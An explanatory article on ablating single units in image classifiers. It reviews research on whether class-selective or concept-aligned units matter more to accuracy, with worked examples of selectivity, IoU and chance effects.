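# Ablating individual units in classifiers, and whether units that match human concepts matter more

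## What removing a unit measures, and what makes a unit interpretable

Unit ablation is a method for studying trained neural networks. A researcher switches off one unit, a small part of the network, then runs the network on test images again and counts how many more mistakes it makes. A large loss of accuracy suggests that the network relied on the unit. Researchers have applied the method mainly to image classifiers, often to find out whether units that respond to things people have words for, such as beds, dog heads or bicycle wheels, matter more to the network than units whose behaviour nobody can name.

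The early experiments measured damage and interpretability in different ways, and their results seem at first to disagree. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, reported that how selectively a unit responds to one class is a poor predictor of how much damage removing it does. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found the same for accuracy over all classes, but also found that removing a unit could greatly reduce accuracy on particular classes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, found that the units that most closely matched human concepts were those that mattered to many classes.

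### Classifiers, layers and units

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label, or class, from a fixed list. It computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest score. Studies in this area often use two collections of photographs: ImageNet, with 1,000 object classes, and Places365, with 365 scene classes such as bedroom, ski resort and airfield.

The classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple computing elements called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of outputs from the previous layer and passes it through a simple nonlinear function, usually one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights over many labelled pictures until the network classifies most of them correctly.

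In a fully connected layer, every neuron takes the whole output of the previous layer as input. A convolutional layer instead has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. Each filter slides across the picture (or the previous layer's output) and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. The result is a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs and low or zero elsewhere. VGG-16, the classifier that Bau and colleagues examined, has 13 convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters, each of which produces a 14 by 14 feature map.

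Morcos and colleagues use "unit" to mean a single neuron in a fully connected layer but an entire feature map in a convolutional layer, and most later work follows this usage. Removing one unit from the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 therefore removes 196 numbers, which is only one 512th of the layer's output. The word "neuron" is used less consistently. Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, use it for a single weight, or one connection between neurons, and point out that deleting a connection is a different operation from switching off a whole unit.

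### How ablation works

The researcher first measures the share of images held out of training that the trained network classifies correctly. The researcher then ablates one unit by fixing its output at zero, at every position and for every image, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The network classifies the same images again, and the difference between the two shares is the accuracy drop for that unit. The researcher then restores the unit and repeats the test with the next one, so testing every unit in a layer of 512 takes 512 such runs.

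Removing a unit means making its output independent of the image. Setting the output to any constant does this, but the choice of constant affects how much the removal harms the classifier. In a network that turns negative sums into zero, a filter outputs zero when its pattern is absent from the image. If a unit is set to zero, the later layers therefore receive the same input from it as they would for an image without the pattern.

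Bau and colleagues force the unit to output zero, while Zhou and colleagues set the unit's own weights and bias (a constant that the unit adds to its sum) to zero so that it contributes nothing to any prediction. Neither group retrains the network afterwards. Retraining would change what the experiment measures, since the remaining units could learn to compensate for the missing one. Engineers who compress networks rely on this compensation when they delete many units and recover the overall accuracy with further training.

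A sensible control is to switch off randomly chosen units as well and see whether this does as much harm. *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, a February 2026 study of an audio network, still uses this control, comparing the loss from switching off neurons tied to one class of sound with the loss from switching off the same number of random neurons.

### Four ways to count the damage

The overall accuracy drop is the fall in accuracy over all the test images. The class accuracy drop is the fall in accuracy on the test images of one class, so each ablation gives one overall drop and one class drop per class. Zhou and colleagues summarise the class drops by the largest, the max class accuracy drop. When every class has the same number of test images, the overall drop is the average of the class drops.

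That average can hide a large loss in a single class. Suppose a classifier has ten classes with 100 test images each, and removing one unit cuts the number of bedrooms it recognises from 80 to 50 but changes nothing else. Accuracy on bedrooms falls by 30 points, but overall accuracy falls by only 3, because the network makes 30 extra mistakes in 1,000 images. If the classifier had 365 classes, again with 100 images each, the same 30 mistakes would be spread over 36,500 images. Overall accuracy would then fall by about 0.08 points, even though accuracy on bedrooms would still fall by 30.

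Removing a unit sometimes improves accuracy on a class, for instance because the network stops mistaking hotel rooms for bedrooms. These gains further hide losses on other classes when only overall accuracy is measured. If three other classes in the ten-class example gained 10 points each, the overall drop would be zero.

The max class accuracy drop has the opposite weakness, because chance can inflate it. Zhou and colleagues had 50 validation images for each ImageNet class, so one changed prediction shifts a class's accuracy by 2 points, and the largest of 1,000 such shifts will always be partly due to chance. A max drop of a few points means little by itself, but one of 20 or 30 points is hard to attribute to chance. To guard against this, Bau and colleagues rank units by how much their removal hurts performance on training images, then measure the effect of removing the top-ranked units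 on held-out images.

Bau and colleagues also measure balanced single-class accuracy, which is how well the network tells one class from all the others. For ski resorts, it is in effect the average of the share of ski resorts that the network recognises and the share of all other scenes that it doesn't label as ski resorts. A network that never answered "ski resort" would score 0% on the first and 100% on the second, which averages to 50%, the level of chance.

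Drops in balanced accuracy can't be compared directly with drops in class accuracy. Suppose the network recognises 70% of ski resorts and correctly rejects 98% of other scenes, which gives a balanced accuracy of 84%. If an ablation cuts the 70% to 40% and leaves the 98% unchanged, class accuracy drops by 30 points but balanced accuracy drops by only 15, to 69%.

A central result from 2018 rests on another measure. To test whether selective units matter more, Morcos and colleagues recorded the change in the network's loss on test images. Loss is the quantity that training reduces, and it rises whenever the network gives the correct class a lower probability, even if the answer stays right. This makes it more sensitive than accuracy, but like the overall accuracy drop, it pools the images of all classes.

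### Class selectivity

The simplest way to describe what a unit responds to is to ask which class excites it most, and by how much. Morcos and colleagues borrowed an index for this from neuroscience. For each test image they average the unit's activation over its whole feature map. They then average over all the images of each class, which gives one mean per class. With m_max for the highest of these means and m_rest for the mean over all the other classes,

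class selectivity = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

A unit with a mean of 3 for bedrooms and 1 for everything else scores (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5. It would score 0 if it responded equally to all classes and 1 if it responded only to bedrooms.

The index does not measure how strongly a unit responds. A unit with means of 0.3 and 0.1 also scores 0.5, and a unit that responds only faintly can be highly selective. Morcos and colleagues note that a unit with a little information about every class scores low. A unit that splits the classes in half also scores low, although it would be very useful to a classifier. With ten classes, a mean of 3 for five of them and 0 for the rest gives only 0.38.

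The score also depends on the number of classes. A unit that responds equally to three classes and to nothing else scores 0.64 if there are ten classes and 0.99 if there are 365. With many classes, a high score therefore does not mean that a unit responds to only one of them.

### Concept alignment

Class selectivity concerns only the classes that a network learns to give as answers, while interpretability, as most people would understand it, concerns concepts. A concept is anything that people can name and point to in a picture, such as an object, a part of an object, a material, a texture or a colour. Bedroom is a class in Places365, and bed is a concept. Nobody labels beds when training a scene classifier, yet Zhou and colleagues found a unit that responded to them. Removing that unit hurt the recognition of youth hostels even more than the recognition of bedrooms.

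The standard procedure for finding such units is network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues, in *Network Dissection*, introduced in 2017. It treats each unit as if it were an attempt to outline one concept in every picture, and scores the attempt. The version of 2020 runs as follows:

1. A separate segmentation network, which labels images pixel by pixel, marks where each concept appears in the held-out images. These markings are the concept masks. The version of 2017 used Broden instead, a collection of images that people had labelled with 1,197 concepts.
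2. The researchers run the images through the classifier and record the unit's activation at every position. They set a threshold that only the top 1% of these activations exceed. In 2017 the figure was 0.5%.
3. They enlarge the unit's coarse map to a finer resolution by interpolation and mark the regions above the threshold as active.
4. They compare the active regions with the mask of every concept and compute the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU), across the whole set of images.
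5. They label the unit with the concept that gives the highest IoU.

The overlap score is

IoU = (area where the unit is active and the concept is present) / (area where the unit is active or the concept is present, or both)

Suppose the images contain one million pixels. The threshold admits 1% of them, so the unit is active on 10,000. Beds cover 20,000 pixels, and 5,000 pixels are both active and part of a bed. The union is then 10,000 + 20,000 − 5,000 = 25,000 pixels, and the IoU is 5,000 / 25,000 = 0.20.

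Scores of this size are good. Bau and colleagues in 2017 counted a unit as a concept detector if its IoU exceeded 0.04, and the 2020 summary of VGG-16 leaves out units below the same level. Scores are low partly because the activation threshold is fixed. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels and the unit can be active on only 1%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1 even when every active pixel falls on the concept.

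A unit with a modest IoU can also be a fair detector. Unit 150 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has an IoU of 9.0% with airplanes. The network's training set has no airplane class, though it has classes for airfields, hangars and runways. Bau and colleagues applied a simple cut-off to the unit's peak activation to separate ImageNet's two airplane classes from its other classes. Balanced accuracy was 85.6% on images the network had not been trained on.

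Across all 512 units of that layer, the procedure found matches for 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Several of these concepts matched more than one unit.

A unit is concept-aligned if its best IoU passes the chosen threshold, and unlabelled otherwise. An unlabelled unit may still be interpretable, because it may respond to something anyone would recognise that is missing from the list of concepts. A labelled unit may also be a poor detector of its concept. When Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) tested units with object labels as classifiers of those objects, they found poor hit rates and many false alarms.

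Dissection does not change the network, and its score does not use the classifier's answers or accuracy. Any link between concept alignment and the damage from ablation must therefore be tested with data. Researchers often do this with Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the units by each measure and compares the two rankings. It equals +1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

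### Three meanings of "relies on"

People may mean different things when they say a network relies on a unit. A drop in accuracy after removing the unit, however accuracy is measured, is direct evidence of only one of them, that the trained network needs the unit to perform as well as it does. The same test works for groups of units. When Bau and colleagues removed the four units in VGG-16's last convolutional layer that mattered most for classifying ski resorts, balanced accuracy for that class fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 reduced it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

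Another meaning is sufficiency, where a few units are enough for the job. Researchers test this by keeping those units and removing the rest. Bau and colleagues kept only the 20 units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts and switched off the other 492 in the layer. Balanced accuracy for ski resorts was still 77.7%, although accuracy over all classes fell to 2.1%. This shows only that the 20 units were sufficient within their own layer, since the twelve convolutional layers before it and the fully connected layers after it stayed intact.

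For ski resorts, the tests of necessity and sufficiency identified the same units, but the two tests can give different results. If two units both respond to beds, either may be enough to recognise a bedroom, and removing only one may not reduce accuracy. Because of this redundancy, a small accuracy drop does not show that the information a unit carries is unimportant.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) tests necessity and sufficiency separately in a language model. A simple classifier reads 9,216 neurons in BERT and decides whether a machine wrote a text. The researchers selected the 53 to 92 most informative neurons and replaced their outputs with average values. For texts from five of the six generators, accuracy fell by at most 0.11 percentage points, hardly more than when they removed random neurons. Their explanation is that thousands of the remaining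 neurons carried much the same information. For the sixth generator, accuracy fell by about one point, well above the random baseline, so redundancy was less complete there.

The remaining meaning is whether the network needed to learn such a unit at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, argue that ablation cannot answer this, because it removes a unit from a network whose other weights were learned with that unit present. A finished network may need its bed detector to recognise bedrooms, even though with slightly different training it would have recognised them just as well by spreading the same information over many units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore added a term to the training loss that penalises class selectivity, which kept strongly selective units from forming, and found that networks could often classify just as well without them.

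A related test is to retrain the network after removal and see whether it can learn to do without what it lost. Chen and colleagues did this with individual weights. After they deleted the largest 10% of weights, accuracy stayed 10–20% below its original level however they retrained the network. Nearly all of the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1%, and accuracy recovered almost fully when they deleted other groups of large weights. They report this result separately from their tests without retraining, and do not treat a weight important by one test as important by the others.

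## The case that selective units are no more important than others

If a classifier recognised cats mainly through a few units that respond to cats, removing one of those units should do more harm than removing a unit with no clear preference. In 2018 Morcos and colleagues did not find this pattern in any of the three networks they tested. In 2020 Leavitt and Morcos trained networks whose units had, on average, very little class selectivity, and these networks classified images almost as well as ordinary ones.

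The ablations suggest that researchers cannot use class selectivity to identify the units a trained classifier needs, and the training experiments suggest that a classifier can work well without forming selective units at all.

### Selectivity and damage in three networks

Morcos and colleagues used networks of very different sizes. The smallest had two hidden layers of 128 fully connected units each and classified MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. An eleven-layer convolutional network classified CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The largest was ResNet-50, a residual network that classified ImageNet. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its result to its own input, so information can also skip the block.

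They ablated each unit in turn and compared the units' ranking by class selectivity with their ranking by how much the ablation changed test loss.

On MNIST the rank correlation was 0.095. Removing selective units did very slightly more damage on the whole, but many highly selective units could be removed with almost no effect. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing a more selective feature map tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

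A correlation over a whole network can mislead, because class selectivity and the damage from ablation both change with depth. Selectivity was higher in later layers in the two convolutional networks, while ablation did more damage in early layers in all three networks. Pooling the layers would give a negative correlation even if selectivity and damage were unrelated within every layer. Morcos and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. Early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship on CIFAR-10, and later layers showed no relationship.

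The result for later layers is more informative, because units that respond to whole objects usually appear there. Units in early layers typically respond to edges, colours and simple textures, which occur in images of every class. Ablating a unit that helps with all ten classes can raise the average loss more than ablating a unit that helps with one, which may be why the less selective units mattered more in the early layers.

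Morcos and colleagues leave open that some units matter more than others and that it is possible to predict which ones. Engineers who compress networks often rank filters by L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of a filter's weights, because removing filters with a large norm tends to do more harm. If class selectivity were also a good predictor of harm, it should increase with the norm. The two were uncorrelated in the ImageNet network and negatively correlated in the CIFAR-10 network.

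Later studies that ablated single units broadly agreed. Leavitt and Morcos note that Amjad and colleagues confirmed the finding in 2018 and that Kanda and colleagues replicated it in 2020. However, when Amjad and colleagues removed many units cumulatively, their results suggested that selectivity was beneficial.

### A check with mutual information

The class selectivity index might have failed to predict damage only because it gives low scores to useful units that carry information about several classes. Morcos and colleagues checked this by repeating the comparisons with mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reduces uncertainty about the class of an image.

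Selectivity and information about the class can rank units in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, identifying an image's class takes about 3.3 bits of information. A unit that fires for every image of one class and for no others has the highest possible selectivity, 1, but supplies only about 0.47 bits. A unit that fires equally for five of the classes and never for the rest supplies 1 bit, even though its selectivity is only about 0.38.

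Mutual information was also generally a poor predictor of damage. The results were somewhat less consistent than for selectivity, with signs of a relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network. This makes it unlikely that the main result came only from how the selectivity index treats units that respond to several classes.

Morcos and Barrett (2018) presented the finding in broader terms for general readers in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a post on DeepMind's website. They contrasted "cat neurons", which are active only for images of cats, with "confusing neurons", which are active for a seemingly random mixture of images. They concluded that interpretable neurons are no more important than confusing ones. The post uses "easily interpretable" and "selective" as synonyms, but the experiments measured only class selectivity.

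### Why networks that memorise break sooner

The 2018 paper was mainly about generalisation, a network's ability to classify images it did not see in training. A large network can reach nearly perfect accuracy on its training images by memorising them, even when their labels are random. Morcos and colleagues expected a network that memorises to depend on more of its units. A learned pattern can be applied to many images, but a network that memorises has to store something for each image separately. It therefore uses more of its capacity, so removing a random unit is more likely to destroy something it needs.

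To test this, they shuffled the labels of a chosen fraction of the training images and trained networks on the result. They then removed units one after another in random order without restoring them, a procedure called cumulative ablation. They removed units from all layers of the networks trained on MNIST, and from the last three layers of the two convolutional networks. They measured accuracy on the training images, because a network trained on shuffled labels cannot do well on new images. Accuracy began near 100% in all the networks and fell to chance once all the units were removed.

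As units were removed, networks trained on shuffled labels lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on true labels, although a larger fraction of shuffled labels did not always mean an earlier loss. Removing units tests only directions that coincide with single units, so Morcos and colleagues also added random noise to all units at once, which disturbs the network along random directions. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the noise also reduced accuracy more in the networks that had memorised shuffled labels.

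Shuffled labels force a network to memorise, so the same difference might not appear among ordinary networks. Morcos and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, varying only the starting weights, the order of the training images and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The five networks that generalised best withstood more cumulative ablation than the five that generalised worst.

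Among all 200 networks, those that withstood ablation better also tended to generalise better. The networks fell into separate groups. Morcos and colleagues thought the training procedure might have caused this grouping, but they saw the same tendency within groups.

The relationship was strong enough to be of some use in choosing training settings. Morcos and colleagues trained another 192 networks, two for each of 96 combinations of settings, and summarised each network's resistance to ablation as the area under its accuracy curve. This area had a rank correlation of 0.914 with test accuracy. When they used it to choose among 48 randomly selected combinations, they picked one of the five best 83% of the time, without any held-out images.

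These experiments show that networks that generalise well depend less on any particular few units. They do not show that the dispensable units are the selective ones, because units were removed in random order. Morcos and colleagues linked robustness to ablation with selectivity by studying batch normalisation, a common training technique that rescales each unit's activations to a standard average and spread. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with batch normalisation withstood cumulative ablation much better than networks trained without it. The units in the batch-normalised networks also had much lower class selectivity and higher mutual information.

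The comparison with dropout suggests that this was not just a general effect of training techniques that discourage memorising. Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. MNIST networks trained with dropout tolerated losing about that fraction of their units, but beyond it, networks that had memorised shuffled labels still lost accuracy much sooner than networks trained on the true labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network can withstand dropout by making just enough copies of the information in a unit.

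They inferred from the batch normalisation result that highly selective units might even be harmful. This evidence is indirect, because batch normalisation affects training in many other ways, and lower selectivity could be a side effect that doesn't improve accuracy. Testing the inference required changing selectivity itself.

### Training a network to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos supplied one in 2020 with the selectivity term that they added to the loss:

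loss = −Σ y_c log(p_c) − α × S

The first term is the usual loss for a classifier, summed over the classes. For each class c, y_c is 1 if c is the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the probability that the network gives to c. S is the mean class selectivity of the network's units, averaged first within each convolutional layer and then across layers, so that layers with many units do not dominate. The sign of α determines whether training encourages or discourages selectivity, and its size determines how strongly.

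When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so training tends to reduce selectivity. The ResNet20 networks that Leavitt and Morcos trained in the ordinary way had a mean selectivity of 0.22, which would add 0.22 to the loss if α were −1. Networks trained with α at −1 ended with a mean selectivity of 0.07. A positive α makes selectivity lower the loss, so training tends to increase selectivity. A term that steers training like this is called a regulariser.

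Training calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, so the method needs a selectivity index that is differentiable, meaning that it changes smoothly with the weights. Leavitt and Morcos excluded the output layer from the calculation because its units must favour particular classes for the network to give an answer.

The first version of their paper, from March 2020, covers ResNet20, a small residual network, and a network closely modelled on VGG16, both trained on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starting points. The 2021 conference version added ResNet18 and ResNet50 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller pictures than ImageNet.

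| Network and images | Usual mean selectivity | Reduction in selectivity | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 2.5-fold | none |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | about 20-fold | about 2 points lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 5-fold | 0.5 points lower |
| VGG16-like, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 10-fold | about 1 point lower |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 1.6-fold | about 2 points higher |
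| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 3-fold | no detectable change |

On CIFAR-10, networks could lose most of their selectivity with little drop in accuracy, but they did not improve. On Tiny ImageNet, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity raised ResNet18's accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. ResNet50 gained about one point, though they trained only five ResNet50 networks per setting.

The gain had a limit, and once the mean selectivity of ResNet18 fell below about 0.10, accuracy dropped further and further below its usual level. The network may have needed a little selectivity, or the extra term may have grown so large that it drew training away from classification. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

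Increasing selectivity did far more damage. With α at 2, ResNet20's accuracy fell from roughly 90% to about 60%, and with α at 5 it fell to about 30%. ResNet18's accuracy fell to about 25% with α at 5. In ResNet18 and the VGG16-like network, even the smallest increase that Leavitt and Morcos tried measurably reduced accuracy. They concluded that ordinary training leaves units about as selective as they can be without harming the network.

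### Could the selectivity have moved elsewhere?

A network might satisfy the penalty by spreading selectivity over several units rather than giving it up. Suppose one unit has an average activation of 3 for cats and 2 for dogs, and another has 2 for cats and 3 for dogs. With only these two classes, each unit has a selectivity of just 0.2. But three times the first activation minus twice the second averages 5 for cats and 0 for dogs. The next layer can easily compute this combination, so the network would still have a perfectly selective direction.

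Leavitt and Morcos tested for this with canonical correlation analysis, a method for comparing two sets of activations that ignores differences that are only a rotation or another reversible linear mixing of the units. They measured the distance between penalised networks that differed only in their random starting points, and the distance between penalised and ordinary networks. If the penalty had merely rotated selectivity into combinations of units, the two distances should have been about equal.

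The distance to ordinary networks was larger at every penalty strength in ResNet20, and at every strength except the weakest in ResNet18. It also grew as the penalty increased. The penalised networks had therefore learned something different from ordinary networks, not just rearranged the same information.

Selectivity could have remained in directions that combine several units, so Leavitt and Morcos looked in each layer for the rotation of the activations that gave the highest class selectivity. In both networks, this maximum fell on average as the penalty increased, so the penalty had reduced selectivity in combinations of units as well as in single units.

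In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum was much the same whatever the strength of the penalty. Leavitt and Morcos suggest that the effect may have been weaker there because these layers are close to the output, which has to be selective. This exception matters because researchers often look for units tuned to objects in the last layers. In those layers, the experiment shows that single units need not be selective, but not that a network can do without selective directions.

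### Other explanations for the damage

The loss of accuracy from increased selectivity needed separate checks because dead units might have explained it. A unit is dead when its weighted sum becomes negative for every training image, so that it always outputs zero and training no longer adjusts it. A network with many dead units has less capacity, and increasing selectivity produced many of them in ResNet20.

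Leavitt and Morcos repeated the experiment with units that scale down negative sums instead of setting them to zero. No units died at any setting, but accuracy still collapsed, with only a minor improvement at the highest values of α. As further evidence, accuracy also collapsed in ResNet18, even though they never found more than 3% of its units dead.

A unit can also get a high score by responding weakly to a few images and not at all to the rest. But with α at 0.7, most units in ResNet20 still responded to more than 80% of images, and accuracy had already fallen by 5%. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the pressure fixed each unit to the class it responded to most at the start of training, and found that practically every unit's top class changed at least once. Introducing the pressure gradually over the first five passes through the training images reduced the loss of accuracy only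 slightly.

They also replaced the selectivity index with d′, which divides the difference between a unit's mean response to its favourite class and its mean response to the rest by the spread of those responses. Raising d′ quickly reduced accuracy, while lowering it had only modest effects and did not improve ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet. Networks therefore tolerate a loss of selectivity much better than an increase under both measures, but the two-point gain depends on the measure.

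The effect also depended on depth. Reducing selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and had little or no effect on ResNet20. Reducing it in only the last three layers made ResNet20 worse and improved ResNet18 by less than half a point, a gain that disappeared with a stronger penalty. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity is less necessary, or more harmful, in early layers than in late ones.

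Meta AI (2020), in a post for general readers about these experiments, compared class selectivity to a car's exhaust, which is related to the car's speed but does not propel it. The post also described follow-up experiments in which less selective networks were more robust to blurred and noisy images but more vulnerable to images deliberately altered to fool them.

### A larger test, and the first epochs of training

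Leavitt and Morcos left open why networks form selective units if they do not need them. They took up this question with Ranadive, Thakurdesai and other colleagues in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), using ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet collection. ResNet-50 has four successive modules, each containing several blocks of layers. The researchers removed units from one module at a time, either starting with the most selective or in random order, and measured the fall in accuracy.

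In the first three modules of a trained network, removing the most selective units did less harm than removing random ones, which agrees with the 2018 results. In the last module, removing the most selective units did more harm. Ranadive and colleagues had expected this because the last layers have to supply the information that distinguishes the classes.

The reversal limits the claim that selective units are no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues had found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers of a network with the same architecture and training images, but they removed one unit at a time and measured loss. Ranadive and colleagues removed many units together and measured accuracy. Because of redundancy among units, the single-unit result can be correct even if selective units near the output matter more as a group.

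Ranadive and colleagues also repeated their tests at different points in training. Average selectivity rose sharply in all modules during the first epoch (one pass through the training images). It then fell within three to five epochs in the first three modules, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last. Removing selective units from the first three modules did more harm in the first epochs than later, most clearly in two of them. Even in the first epochs, it did less harm than removing random units.

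They then used the regulariser to prevent selectivity from rising in the early and intermediate layers. Networks penalised from the start of training performed significantly worse than ordinary ones, but those penalised only from the fifth epoch onward performed about as well. The researchers concluded that selective units in these layers are left over from an early phase in which they helped the network to learn.

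Ranadive and colleagues say that the mechanism remains unknown, but they offer a speculative explanation. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a single linear layer, and activations in early and late layers were closely similar by one measure in the first epochs. Early layers might then learn crude class detectors that later layers use as a shortcut until better features replace them.

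The result qualifies the conclusion that networks do not need to learn selective units. Leavitt and Morcos had penalised selectivity in smaller networks from the start of training, with little harm or even a benefit. On ImageNet, a penalty during the first few epochs did lasting damage. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that early and intermediate layers can lose selectivity later in training with little effect on final accuracy.

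### From class selectivity to interpretability

Morcos and colleagues say that they did not examine feature selectivity. This is a unit's preference for something in the picture, such as a wheel or a patch of grass, that need not belong to a single class. They describe a class as a very abstract feature, which gives some reason to expect similar results for other features, but they leave that question to further work.

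In a network with ten classes, a unit that responds to wheels might be active for cars, trucks and aeroplanes. It would then score lower on class selectivity than a unit that responds only to trucks, even if people found both equally easy to understand. A group of units with low selectivity can therefore contain clear detectors of common features alongside units that nobody can interpret. Comparing this group with the selective units is not the same as comparing uninterpretable units with interpretable ones, although the DeepMind post implied that it was.

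*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) takes a similar step. It calls the units that network dissection matched to human concepts selective, then concludes, mainly from the regulariser experiments, that selectivity is not necessary for better performance. Those experiments changed how strongly units favoured classes but did not measure how well units matched concepts.

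There is also some evidence that other kinds of selectivity behave differently from class selectivity. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study in which Jumpei Ukita examined units selective for edge orientation. Removing these units reduced accuracy more than removing units with little preference for an orientation, and networks with more orientation selectivity generalised better. This does not settle what happens with concepts such as beds or wheels, because the orientation of an edge is a much simpler property than an object or a scene.

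Bau, Zhou and colleagues found in 2017 that networks with more concept-selective units tended to perform better on a separate dataset of action images. Morcos and colleagues replied that Bau, Zhou and colleagues had counted units across networks of different sizes and depths. A larger network would contain more such units even if the proportion stayed the same, and deeper networks tend to have more selective units. This objection weakens the 2017 finding as evidence that concept-selective units improve performance, but it is not evidence that those units are unimportant.

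### What a network can learn and what it uses

Meta AI concluded from the regulariser that if researchers can train networks to recognise cats equally well without cat neurons, they should not try to understand networks by focusing on those neurons. This does not follow for a network that has cat neurons, because a trained network may depend on units that it could have learned to do without.

Leavitt and Morcos accept part of this point. They write that ablation studies show selectivity can affect the performance of trained networks, and that networks trained with the penalty may have learned different solutions. Their comparison of activations makes different solutions likely, because penalised networks differed from ordinary ones by more than a rotation. This difference is good evidence that the penalty removed selectivity instead of hiding it, but it also makes a penalised network a poor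 guide to how an ordinary one recognises cats.

Experiments with the regulariser provide good evidence about what training requires in small and medium-sized image classifiers. To learn whether a particular network uses its selective units, researchers have to intervene in that network. The 2018 ablations did this, so they are more direct evidence that selective units have no special importance. But they measured loss across all classes together, so they could not show whether removing a selective unit mainly hurt performance on one class.

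## The case that single units matter to particular classes

A few months after Morcos and colleagues published their result, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ablation of single units and recorded the accuracy drop for each class. They confirmed that no single unit mattered much to overall accuracy, but found that most units in the last convolutional layer of one network mattered a good deal to at least one class. They also found that selective units mattered more to individual classes than unselective ones did. In 2020 Bau and colleagues extended the argument to small groups of units.

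### Beds, waterfalls and trade signs

Zhou and colleagues used AlexNet, which has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, and ResNet18, a residual network. They trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNet and on Places365. They measured the drops on 200 validation images per class for Places365 and 50 per class for ImageNet.

Unit 115 in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues removed it from the network trained on Places365, overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. With 200 images per class, that is 46 fewer youth hostel images and 30 fewer bedroom images classified correctly. The overall drop of 0.2 points is roughly 146 extra mistakes in 73,000 images, so these two classes account for about half of them.

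Another unit in the same network responds to waterfalls. Removing it cut accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points and also hurt recognition of fountains and hot springs. In the AlexNet trained on ImageNet, removing a unit that responded to trade signs on a white background lowered accuracy most for ambulances, tow trucks and pop bottles, presumably because all three often carry lettering.

Zhou and colleagues picked out these examples, so the figures for whole layers are better evidence. In the three convolutional layers they plotted for the Places365 network, removing any one unit reduced overall accuracy by less than 1 point. But for more than half of the units in conv5, removing the unit reduced accuracy on the most affected class by more than 10 points, and the largest drop was 50 points.

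A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, even if no other class improves. Leavitt and Morcos, summarizing this work, attribute the small overall drops to gains in other classes. Zhou and colleagues did see gains, but they were slight, and the classes that gained had no obvious connection with the unit.

The two measures also lead to opposite conclusions about selectivity. Across all units of the AlexNet trained on Places365, ablating more selective units tended to reduce overall accuracy less, in line with the results of Morcos and colleagues, but to cause a larger max class accuracy drop. Concept alignment showed the same pattern, though its link with the max drop was weaker. A waterfall detector can therefore matter less than an unselective unit to overall accuracy but far more to recognizing waterfalls.

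### How large a drop can chance produce?

Part of any max class accuracy drop is due to chance, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much. Suppose that removing a unit changes the network's success on 5% of the images at random, with as many answers going from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The unit then has no special role in any class, and the expected change in each class's accuracy is zero. The actual changes still scatter around zero, with a standard deviation of

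√(0.05 / n)

where n is the number of test images in the class.

With the 200 images per class of Places365, the standard deviation of the change in a class's accuracy is about 1.6 points. The largest of 365 such changes will typically be about three standard deviations from zero, so a unit with no special role would show a max class accuracy drop of nearly 5 points. Chance produces larger drops on ImageNet, which has fewer images per class and more classes. With 50 images per class, the standard deviation is 3.2 points, and the largest of 1,000 changes will typically be about 10 points. A max drop of 10 points could therefore be due to chance on ImageNet, but this is unlikely on Places365.

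The 5% is an assumption, but the conclusion for Places365 does not depend much on it. For chance alone to produce a typical max drop of 10 points, removing one unit would have to change the outcome for about 23% of all images at random, which is implausible for one of the 256 units in conv5. Chance may inflate many of the drops that Zhou and colleagues measured, but it cannot explain why more than half of the units exceed 10 points, let alone why removing one unit lost 100 correct classifications among 200 waterfall images.

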